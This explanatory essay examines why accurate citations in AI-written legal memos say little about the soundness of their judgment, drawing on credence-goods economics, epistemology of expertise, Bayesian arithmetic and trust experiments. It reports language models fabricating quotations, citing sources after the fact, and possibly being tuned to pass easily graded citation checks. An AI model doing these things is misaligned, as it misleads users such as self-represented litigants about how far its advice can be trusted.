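# How accurate citations and facts can hide errors of judgment in AI output

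## Which parts of an AI answer can a reader check?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write legal memos, literature reviews and medical summaries. Their answers contain facts that a reader can look up, such as names, dates, statute numbers and quotations. They also contain judgments about which facts matter, what a source implies and what the person asking should do next. These judgments are harder to settle, and sometimes nobody can settle them. A reader who looks up all the facts and finds them correct still has to decide how far to trust the judgments.

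Lawyers cite their sources in the text, so legal writing is a convenient example of how citations and facts mix with judgment. The client, the case and the state of Franklin in the short memo below are invented.

> Ms. Ortiz may stop paying rent on her bakery until the landlord repairs the roof. In *Delgado v. Marsh Street Holdings*, 58 Frank. 2d 311, 316 (2009), the Franklin Supreme Court held that a tenant may withhold rent when a landlord ignores a written request for repairs, because "the duty to pay and the duty to repair stand or fall together." Ms. Ortiz wrote to her landlord in March and had no reply. She should withhold the full rent from June.

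The numbers refer to volume 58 of the second series of Franklin's law reports, starting at page 311, with the quoted words on page 316. The four-sentence memo makes at least nine claims.

| Claim | What would settle it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| *Delgado* exists | A search in a case database | Lookup |
| The volume and page number lead to *Delgado* | The same search | Lookup |
| The quotation is exact | A word search in the opinion | Lookup |
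| The words are on page 316 | A copy with the official page breaks | Lookup |
| The court held what the memo attributes to it | Reading the opinion | Reading |
| *Delgado* is still good law | A service that tracks later decisions, then any decision it flags | Lookup, sometimes reading |
| *Delgado* is the right case to rely on | Knowledge of the other cases | Judgment |
| The rule covers Ms. Ortiz's situation | Comparing her facts with Delgado's | Judgment |
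| She should withhold the full rent | Weighing what she stands to gain and lose | Judgment |

A lookup check takes seconds or minutes, and two people who make it will get the same result. A reading check takes longer and needs someone who can follow a judicial opinion, but the source contains the answer. There is no easy test of judgment that everyone accepts, and two good property lawyers could read everything relevant and still disagree about what Ms. Ortiz should do.

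Suppose the first six claims are all true. Delgado rented an apartment, but Ms. Ortiz rents a shop, and the court may have meant its rule only for homes. A later Franklin case about shop leases may also have gone the other way. In that case, the memo's worst fault is an omission, which a reader can't find by checking only what the memo says. *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes how an appellate lawyer can make this mistake. The lawyer asks the AI for a case that stands for some proposition, confirms that it does, and stops without learning of the contrary authority. If Ms. Ortiz follows the memo and the rule does not cover her, she may lose the bakery even though every citation is correct.

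The table's first five rows correspond closely to mistakes that turn up in court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and sorted the errors found in real cases into five types: a citation to a case that doesn't exist, a citation number that belongs to a different case, a wrong page, a misquotation, and a real case cited for something it does not support. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, points out that a database lookup exposes the first two, while the other three require reading the opinion. The list leaves out the errors in the table's later rows, which is understandable because the project's purpose was to build a test for citation checkers. Such a test needs errors that a grader can mark as errors, and it is much harder to get everyone to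 agree that a brief relies on a poor choice of authority.

### What a check costs, and for whom

How easily a reader can check a claim depends on their skill, time and access to sources, so one reader may be able to check a claim that another can't.

Page numbers are the clearest example of a simple claim that can be hard to check. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added some case summaries written by language models, and had AI agents look for the mistakes using legal databases and web searches. The agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. A page number is about the most mechanical claim in a legal memo, and anyone with the right book could check it, but for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis, two subscription services,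 carry the official page breaks.

CourtListener, a large free database of American court opinions, also has gaps, and it doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Liu and colleagues found that it returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in their test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 65.9% of those as fabrications. A person working alone could easily make the same mistake, so a reader can't always settle whether a case exists by looking it up.

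A judge's clerk with a Westlaw account could check the first six rows of the table in a morning. Ms. Ortiz, representing herself with a free website, might get stuck on the page number, not know how to find out whether *Delgado* is still good law, and misread the holding. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that litigants without lawyers rarely have the skills to verify legal information from a chatbot, and that the chatbot may be the only advice some of them get. Public institutions can make checking easier. Canada's free database, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of cases decided after 2001, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

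Expertise also makes the bottom rows quicker to assess. A specialist in commercial leases might see at a glance that *Delgado* is the wrong case, but this is still a judgment. Ms. Ortiz has no procedure for confirming that the specialist is right, and another specialist might disagree.

A check can be easy to make even when readers are unlikely to think of making it. Ehrlich considers an invented quotation from a real case the hardest error to detect, harder than a misstated holding, because the model imitates the court's style and usually gets the substance right. A good fake therefore gives the reader no reason to compare it with the original. Yet the comparison itself is easy. The GPT-5 agent caught nearly all the altered quotations, and software such as Westlaw's QuickCheck automatically compares anything inside quotation marks with the original.

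### Credence qualities

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, gives the example of an orange. Weighing it is cheap and accurate, yet "what is weighed is seldom what is truly valued." The buyer wants juice, which the skin hides until the orange is cut open. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence* for qualities that a buyer cannot readily assess even after the purchase. Their standard example is a repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was enough to fix the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

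The survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice that if a mechanic replaces a part in your car, you should ask for the old one. Having the old part shows that the mechanic removed it, but not whether the car needed a new one, unless you can inspect the part and recognize a defect. Similarly, a reader who follows a link in an AI answer and finds a real case knows that the case exists, but may not be able to tell whether the AI was right to rely on it.

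According to the survey, the difficulty also varies with the buyer. A customer who can make the diagnosis may face no credence problem. The survey cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families differ from other people in more than medical knowledge, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

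*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a market experiment, with 936 participants, on whether it helps buyers to be able to verify what a seller supplied. Sellers knew whether each buyer needed a high or a low quality of service, and buyers knew only the prices. In some versions, buyers could verify which quality they had received. In others, the seller was liable, meaning that the service had to be good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Standard theory predicts that either rule should be enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability mattered a great deal and verifiability had at best a minor effect.

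That result does not transfer directly to AI, because the sellers were people who could make money by cheating, while a language model does not earn more by recommending a bigger repair. The information problem does carry over, so *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats expert services, including medical, financial and legal advice from language models, as credence goods. If anything, Ms. Ortiz is worse off than the motorist, who can at least see whether the car starts. If she withholds rent and the landlord gives in, that could be because the memo was right or because the landlord had a bad lawyer.

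### How a real citation ends up beside a wrong statement

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore reminds judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is not always the most accurate. A model trained on thousands of legal citations can produce a new one with a plausible volume and page number for a case that does not exist.

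Developers deal with this partly through retrieval. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a search component finds relevant documents and the language model drafts an answer that can draw on them, often with a citation in the text. Ehrlich accepts that legal products built this way meaningfully reduce the risk of wholly invented cases. But the database limits only which cases the model can cite, not what it writes about them. The model still composes each sentence by prediction, even with the documents in its input, and it can misstate a holding or present a paraphrase as a quotation. Retrieval most surely reduces the errors in the top rows of the table, which a reader with database access could have caught anyway. Auditors of legal research tools, who score whether a source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is legally correct, call a claim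 *misgrounded* when its source is real but does not support it or does not apply.

A citation may also have nothing to do with how the model got its answer. The model may already have the answer from its training, write it down, and then cite whichever document looks closest. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with one citation. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from that answer onto the end of an unrelated passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage was still there.

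On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the doctored passage in this way for between 9% and 15% of its cited claims. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, it did so for 3%. These figures measure how easily planted words fooled a small model, not how often a commercial legal product cites the wrong source. But the experiment suggests that a language model may produce a sentence first and add the citation afterwards, so even a citation that supports its sentence may have played no part in producing it. A footnote in a colleague's memo is different, because readers take it to mean that the colleague found the case, read it, and wrote the sentence because of it.

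### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether any of this misleads people depends on what they believe and what they do, which may not match. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that draws on studies of pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. This attitude rests on beliefs about what the machine can do, whereas reliance is a behavior. Ms. Ortiz may seriously doubt the memo but act on it because she cannot afford a lawyer. A clerk may think highly of a research tool and still check every citation because the judge insists.

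Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust *overtrust* and too little *distrust*. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Similarly, reliance is calibrated when people act on correct output and reject wrong output. Accepting wrong output is *overreliance*.

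The review also describes the *functional specificity* of trust, which is high when trust follows the capabilities of each part of a system and low when it follows the system as a whole. This matters for mixed answers. Suppose a research tool gets 98% of its case names and 70% of its advice right, and a reader sees equal amounts of each. If the reader expects 84% of everything to be correct, they are right on average but trust the case names too little and the advice too much.

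Ehrlich describes a small example of this going wrong. An AI-assisted brief cited the same case three times. The first citation was accurate, and so was the discussion accompanying the second. The third came with a fabricated quotation that neatly summed up what Ehrlich had already verified. Ehrlich caught it only by going back to check just before passing the brief on for filing, and writes that the accuracy of the earlier citations "had done its work on me." This is one lawyer's recollection, and a word search could have exposed the error. Psychologists would probably relate it to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. A word search can't check the items in the bottom rows of the table, so a reader who has become similarly trusting has no quick way to discover a mistake there.

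Facts and citations that check out may be some evidence that the judgment in an answer is sound. People routinely judge experts by their care over small things, and they are often right to. Whether the same inference works for a language model depends on whether its factual and citation errors tend to occur alongside its errors of judgment.

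## When is accuracy on the checked parts a reason to trust the rest?

Philosophers discuss this as a problem about testimony, or learning from what others say. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have good grounds for thinking the expert has some.

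Goldman imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice could compare their arguments, count the other experts on each side, check credentials, look for signs of bias, or ask how often each expert has been right before. Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these, but it raises a puzzle, because novices who can't tell true from false in the expert's field can't judge the expert's past answers either.

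Goldman's solution is that a claim can be *esoteric*, or out of a novice's reach, at one time and *exoteric*, or within reach, later. In 2000, ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is. Similarly, a driver who can't say which repair will fix a car can see whether it starts afterwards. Luck is a poor explanation for a right answer when there are countless wrong ones, as there were for the engineers who first tried to land a spaceship on the moon. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for.

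Looking up the citations in Ms. Ortiz's memo resembles Goldman's test, but it uses one kind of claim to judge another. An astronomer's past eclipse predictions are evidence about the next prediction of the same kind. Ms. Ortiz would be checking that *Delgado* exists in order to trust the memo on whether *Delgado* covers a bakery. A closer equivalent would be to compare earlier memos from the same source with what judges later decided on the questions in them.

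Goldman defines expertise as a large stock of true beliefs together with the skill to apply them to new questions. A citation check tests only the beliefs. Lawyers tend to develop both together, because they learn cases by reading and arguing about them. Retrieval can give a language model more facts without improving its skill at applying them.

### Objections to track records

Levy (*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, 2024) agrees that people use the kinds of evidence Goldman describes, but argues that this evidence only extends trust they already have. People who trust the wrong institutions will use those institutions' credentials and prizes to find more of the wrong experts. Levy also uses the example of a mechanic, whose new brake pads can work well even if the old ones didn't need replacing. You could ask friends what their mechanics advise, but your friends may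 drive differently. A proper comparison would need a wide sample of drivers, randomly assigned to mechanics.

Levy adds that it takes expertise to judge whether a record is relevant. Experts engage in *epistemic trespassing* when they rely on their own assessment to settle questions outside their field, as when an authority on how viruses evolve pronounces on whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Levy argues that novices who choose between experts in a lasting dispute are doing much the same thing with less knowledge. Ms. Ortiz would need to know whether skill with citations carries over to choosing and applying cases, and her experience running a bakery would not help her find out. Levy also objects that the two sides in a public controversy will dispute the record itself, as climate contrarians dispute the temperature record. That matters less here, because nobody has much reason to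 dispute the page on which *Delgado* starts.

These problems are more serious in some fields than in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if it produces results that an average adult can judge, and *subtle* if it doesn't. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust it. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such a connection a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognize other experts. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. Legal advice seems to fall in between, since clients can see who won but often can't tell why.

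People on a cognitive island have to choose experts using their own judgment, and Nguyen worries that someone with mistaken views will choose experts who reinforce them. A reader could do something similar with a single memo. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn distinguish between outcome-based updating, where you adjust your trust after learning whether the source was right, and belief-based updating, where you can only compare what the source says with what you already think. They report "disastrous" results for perhaps the most promising belief-based model. When Ms. Ortiz looks up a citation, she learns whether the memo was right about it. She may have only her own opinion to judge the advice by, and if she already feels that she owes her landlord nothing, a memo that agrees with her will seem reliable.

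Track records can mislead even when they are perfectly accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. They could all see how well the others had predicted past tosses. When they gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records, their estimates were less accurate on average than when each relied on their own tosses. A few had been lucky early on, and the others moved toward their views. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar that it was hardly possible to tell from the records who was more accurate. Waiting for 50 tosses before listening to anyone greatly improved accuracy.

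Records of accurate citations could become just as uninformative if every legal product draws on a good database. But in Huang's simulation the scientists' opinions also converged, so it mattered less which scientist you listened to. Legal products could become equally good at citations and still differ widely in judgment.

### Anonymous tips

American courts have had to decide when police may believe the part of a tip they can't check because the parts they can check are accurate. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an anonymous call to Montgomery police. The caller said that Vanessa White would leave an apartment at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight, drive to Dobey's Motel, and have about an ounce of cocaine with her in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car, watched a woman get into it, and followed her for four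 miles along the most direct route to the motel. They stopped her just short of it and found marijuana in the case and a little cocaine in her purse.

The court upheld the stop, though it called the case close. It accepted that an informant who is right about some things is probably right about others, but it gave little weight to the car, because anyone could have seen it in the parking lot. The caller's knowledge of where White was about to go mattered more. The court reasoned that few people know another person's plans, and that someone who knew White's was likely to know about her crimes as well. Justice Stevens doubted this in his dissent, because neighbors often know when someone leaves home and where she is going, but don't usually know what is in her briefcase.

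In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a simpler tip. An anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him there, searched him, and found a gun. The justices unanimously ruled the search unlawful. An accurate description of someone's appearance helps police find the right person, but it doesn't show that the caller knows about a hidden crime. Finding the gun didn't justify the search, because the officers didn't know about it until they had searched him.

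A real case name in a legal memo is little evidence that the memo's reasoning is sound, because any system with access to a legal database can supply one, however badly it reasons.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

In *White*, inside information could explain both the caller's accurate predictions and an accurate accusation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalized this kind of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, a correlation between two events suggests that one causes the other or that they have a common cause. A common cause *screens off* the correlation, which means that once you know whether the cause is present, learning about one event gives you no more information about the other.

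Suppose that clean citations (C) and sound judgment (J) in legal memos have a common cause, the writer's care. Careful writers check their page numbers, look for contrary cases, and think about whether a rule for apartments applies to shops. Clean citations might also improve judgment directly, because a writer who has the real opinion at hand may read it, but this example leaves that out. The figures are invented.

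Suppose half of all writers are careful and half are careless. Careful writers get the judgment right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, so a reader who has checked nothing should expect sound judgment 70% of the time. Careful writers' citations are free of errors 95% of the time, and careless writers' 40% of the time.

Out of 1,000 memos, 675 then have clean citations, 475 by careful writers and 200 by careless ones. The judgment is sound in 90% of these careful writers' memos and half of the careless writers', or 78% overall. Of the 325 memos that fail the citation check, only 25 are by careful writers, and the judgment is sound in 53% of the 325. A pass therefore raises the reader's confidence in the judgment from 70% to 78%, and a failure lowers it to 53%.

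Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the general form. After a pass, the odds that the writer is careful are the earlier odds multiplied by P(C | careful) / P(C | careless), where the vertical bar means "given." In this example the ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so even odds become 2.4 to 1. The effect on judgment is then:

P(J | C) − P(J) = [P(J | careful) − P(J | careless)] × [P(careful | C) − P(careful)]

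With these figures, that is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points. If care makes no difference to judgment, or if careless writers' citations are accurate as often as careful writers', one of the factors is zero and passing the citation check is no evidence of good judgment.

If every writer had a tool that looks up and corrects citations, careful writers' citations might be error-free 99% of the time and careless writers' 95%, but both groups' judgment would stay the same.

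| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clean citations among careful writers | 95% | 99% |
| Clean citations among careless writers | 40% | 95% |
| Ratio for a pass | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| Memos that pass | 67.5% | 97% |
| Sound judgment before any check | 70% | 70% |
| Sound judgment after a pass | 78% | 70% |
| Sound judgment after a failure | 53% | 57% |

With the tool, careful writers pass the check 99% of the time and careless writers 95%, so a clean set of citations is very weak evidence that the writer was careful. One bad citation is much stronger evidence that the writer was careless, because careless writers fail five times as often, 5% of the time against 1%.

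Unfortunately, the tool also makes citation-check failures rare, cutting them from about a third of memos to 3%, so a reader seldom gets the warning. With or without the tool, 300 of the 1,000 memos contain unsound judgment. The tool raises the number of those that pass the citation check from about 148 to 287.

Whatever role care or other causes play, a pass can raise the probability that a memo is sound only by a limited amount. Memos that are both sound and clean can't outnumber sound memos, so P(J | C) can't exceed P(J) / P(C). If 70% of memos are sound and 97% pass, at most about 72% of those that pass are sound.

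Repeated passes add evidence slowly. If every memo is a separate test of the same writer, 21 clean memos in a row with the tool shift the odds as far as one clean memo without it. Even this overstates the evidence, because a long run of clean citations may only show that the tool works.

### Repaired citations and selected systems

A lookup tool weakens the link between accurate citations and sound judgment because one component supplies the citations and another supplies the judgment. Police face a similar problem with controlled buys, in which an informant buys drugs under officers' supervision. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Probable Cause*, a successful buy is weak evidence that the informant is reliable, because the informant is only following officers' instructions. The buy would probably count as evidence of reliability if the informant had started the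 investigation.

What happens to the memos that fail also matters. Suppose a law firm checks the 1,000 memos written without the tool and throws away the 325 with bad citations. The judgment is sound in 78% of the memos it sends out. If the firm instead corrects the bad citations and sends out all 1,000, the judgment is sound in 70%. The citations are clean in both cases, so clients can't tell whether the firm discarded or corrected the failed memos by checking the citations again.

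Throwing away the failures works only while writers aren't writing to pass the test. Clean citations are good evidence in the example because most careless writers don't manage them. If clients start to hire on the basis of clean citations, careless writers will have a reason to improve their citations and nothing else, and their 40% rate of clean citations will climb toward 95%. Goldman mentions a similar warning from the legal scholar Scott Brewer about judging experts by their demeanor, which is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses.

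A developer who keeps adjusting a language model until its citations are accurate may produce the same result without meaning to mislead anyone. Training that rewards features a grader can easily check may also produce it.

### Are human experts any different?

People trust human experts on much the same grounds as they trust a language model. For a lawyer who works alone, it is reasonable to infer sound judgment from accurate citations, because the same person found the case, read it and decided that it applied. Checking page numbers is dull, and someone who does it conscientiously has probably done other dull things, such as searching for later cases about shop leases.

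But many lawyers do not work alone. If a paralegal corrects all the citations in a partner's memo, their accuracy is evidence about the paralegal. A client should infer as little about the partner's judgment from those citations as about a language model's judgment from citations it produced with a lookup tool. How the memo was produced matters more here than whether a human wrote it.

Accuracy on the checked parts can also be weak evidence about the rest when people do all their own work. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes, half in jest, finding the economists who accepted an early date for the settlement of the Americas when that was unpopular, and investing in whatever they recommend. If general reasoning ability exists, this should work at least a little. But the two subjects have little else in common, so most investors would want better evidence.

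In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. If this is right, and care helps no more than expertise does, then careful judgments are hardly more likely to be true than careless ones, and accurate citations are poor evidence of good judgment in people too.

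This can't be true of everything experts do, since astronomers, unlike novices, predict eclipses. But Goldman's examples of expert success come from fields with clear results. Goldman is more doubtful where results are less clear, and cites Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals questionable despite their credentials. Mizrahi's argument is strongest on uncertain questions, such as whether to withhold rent.

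A novice judging a human expert can also use Goldman's other kinds of evidence, such as agreement from other experts. Ms. Ortiz could similarly ask a second chatbot. Goldman shows that a second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. A source that would agree 80% of the time in either case adds nothing, and Goldman calls it a *non-discriminating reflector*. Two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake about shop leases. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers who had each researched the question.

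### When the inference still works for AI

The philosopher Edward Craig proposed that a good informant needs both competence and a detectable sign of it, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Accurate citations are easy to detect, but whether they are a sign of competence depends on how the system produces them.

If a model without a database gives the right volume and page for *Delgado*, its training text probably discussed the case often. That familiarity could also help it state the holding correctly, so the correct citation is some evidence that the holding is right. But familiarity with *Delgado* might not help the model with a more obscure decision about shop leases.

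Passing a harder check should be a stronger reason to trust the rest. To describe a holding accurately, a model has to work out which facts the court relied on, and it needs those same facts to decide whether the rule covers a bakery. A database lookup can correct a page number without any of this work. So a reader with time for only one check will probably learn more about the memo's judgment by reading *Delgado* than by confirming every number in the citation.

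The best evidence would be a record of how often the system's past judgments were right, as in Goldman's eclipse example. Specialists could grade a sample of its past advice, or a developer could test it on old disputes and compare its answers with what the courts decided. A developer can test the same language model on thousands of disputes, which nobody could do with a lawyer. The model must not have seen the outcomes in training, and the results would apply only to that version and to similar questions. Ms. Ortiz would also have to trust whoever did the grading, which is Levy's point about extending trust.

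A failed check is still a good reason to doubt the rest of an answer, as long as the citation is actually wrong and not just missing from a free database. Replacing a wrong citation with a correct one does not restore the memo's credibility. With the figures for the lookup tool, the chance that the judgment is sound is 57% both before and after the reader makes the correction.

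## Do people carry trust from one task to another?

Ms. Ortiz may just form an opinion of the chatbot and apply it to everything it writes. She is unlikely to work out how much accurate citations should raise her confidence in the memo's advice. The closest evidence on whether people carry trust between tasks this way comes from experiments in which participants used one AI system for several tasks, or several machines at once.

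### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work through three tasks with a simulated AI assistant: looking for errors in sentences, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on the sentences, 60% on the trips and 90% on the pictures, and used all six possible task orders. On each of the 7,200 trials, the participant either answered or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right. Participants also gave an estimate before each task began.

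These starting estimates depended on the previous task. If one participant finished a task 10 percentage points more confident in the AI than another, they started the next task about 3 points more confident, or 4 points by a simpler statistical method. So if one person finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90% of the time and another thought 50%, they would start the grammar questions about 12 points apart, even though the AI was equally bad at grammar for both.

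The researchers treat any carryover of trust as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and if some assistants are better than others at most things, good answers about pictures are some evidence that the assistant is also good at grammar. Participants couldn't know in advance that this assistant's accuracy varied so much. The experiment shows that people generalize from one task to the next, but not that they generalize too much.

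Part of the pattern may also exist because some people are optimistic about AI and give high estimates throughout. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started their tasks about 8 points more confident. The main analysis gives each participant a separate baseline, which should remove some of this effect. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, but it no longer did once the analysis included what participants believed about that accuracy. This is what you would expect if experience changed participants' opinion of the assistant and they carried that opinion into the next task.

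Within a task, participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' theorem prescribes. A mistaken first impression could therefore last for much of a ten-trial task. It also affected whether participants let the AI answer, since those who thought it more accurate were more likely to do so.

In all three tasks, participants learned the right answer after every trial. Ms. Ortiz can get feedback like this on the memo's citations but not on its advice, so if the citations gave her a mistaken impression of the advice, nothing would correct it.

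### Most answers change nothing

An earlier and larger survey found much less carryover. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks, from law to tracking which players had swapped positions in a soccer match. They use the term *human generalization function* for how people use one answer to predict how the model will do on another question.

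When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs produced no revision, so they had to train a model to find pairs that would change people's minds and use more of those. People's revisions depended on the subject. The model predicts that someone who sees a wrong answer in chemistry will probably revise their estimate for a question about metabolism, but that a correct answer about a sitcom is unlikely to affect what they expect in arithmetic.

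So success at one task doesn't always raise trust in others. This is compatible with the results of Biswas and colleagues, because one answer is much weaker evidence than ten, and some respondents may not bother to move an estimate by a point or two. Whether accurate citations in a legal memo raise trust in its analysis depends largely on whether readers see citing cases and applying them as related skills. Many readers probably do, because both look like knowing the law.

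People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% in the model. They also seemed to learn little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one. If readers assume that a cited case exists, finding it may add little to their trust in the advice, while learning that it was fabricated could reduce that trust a lot.

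One of the survey's examples mixes fact and judgment, as a memo does. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. People who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that the model could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, but Llama-2 answered that question incorrectly.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's estimated expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. For a user willing to rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). For a user who needs to be 99% sure, which makes wrong answers count 99 times as heavily, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Larger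 models therefore misled cautious users slightly more, but the expectations came from a model of the survey responses, and the AI systems tested are now several generations old.

The reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on those systems, though. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second can do more, but a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers, while a user of the first will stick to arithmetic.

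### What people expect AI to find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do, which they call *human projection*. They gave ChatGPT 414 problems from standardized math tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Yet participants asked to predict its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Their confidence rose more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

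Few lawyers could recite the volume and page numbers of forty cases. Readers who expect this to be equally hard for AI may be very impressed by a page of perfect citations, even if the AI took them from a database. The experiment used math problems, so applying its results to citations is an extrapolation.

Experience doesn't always correct projection. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to assign a math problem to a human or to AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems and AI at the hard ones, so the best policy was to split the work. Yet when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box."

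People can also lose trust for poor reasons. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents failed answers from Dewey, a chatbot that usually gives very useful parenting advice. All the failed answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If you ask which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the unreasonable ones.

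A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker pattern. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on complex ones. That difference could easily have been chance, although answers to a secondary questionnaire did differ between the two kinds of failure.

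This may be because participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, so they could learn where the tool failed without relying on what a person would find hard. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment saw only one result before revising their estimates. But 60 results weren't enough for everyone in the delegation experiment, so the amount of experience can't be the whole explanation.

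All of these tasks had right answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines economic choices with no right answer, such as whether to take a risky reward or a safe one. Participants made their own choices and then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict choices close to their own, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

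Withholding rent is a gamble of this kind. Ms. Ortiz might trust the chatbot's advice because she assumes it weighed the risk of eviction as she would, whatever she thinks of its citations. An experimenter who found that she trusted the advice would still have to show that the citations contributed to that trust.

### Gauges, drones and oxygen masks

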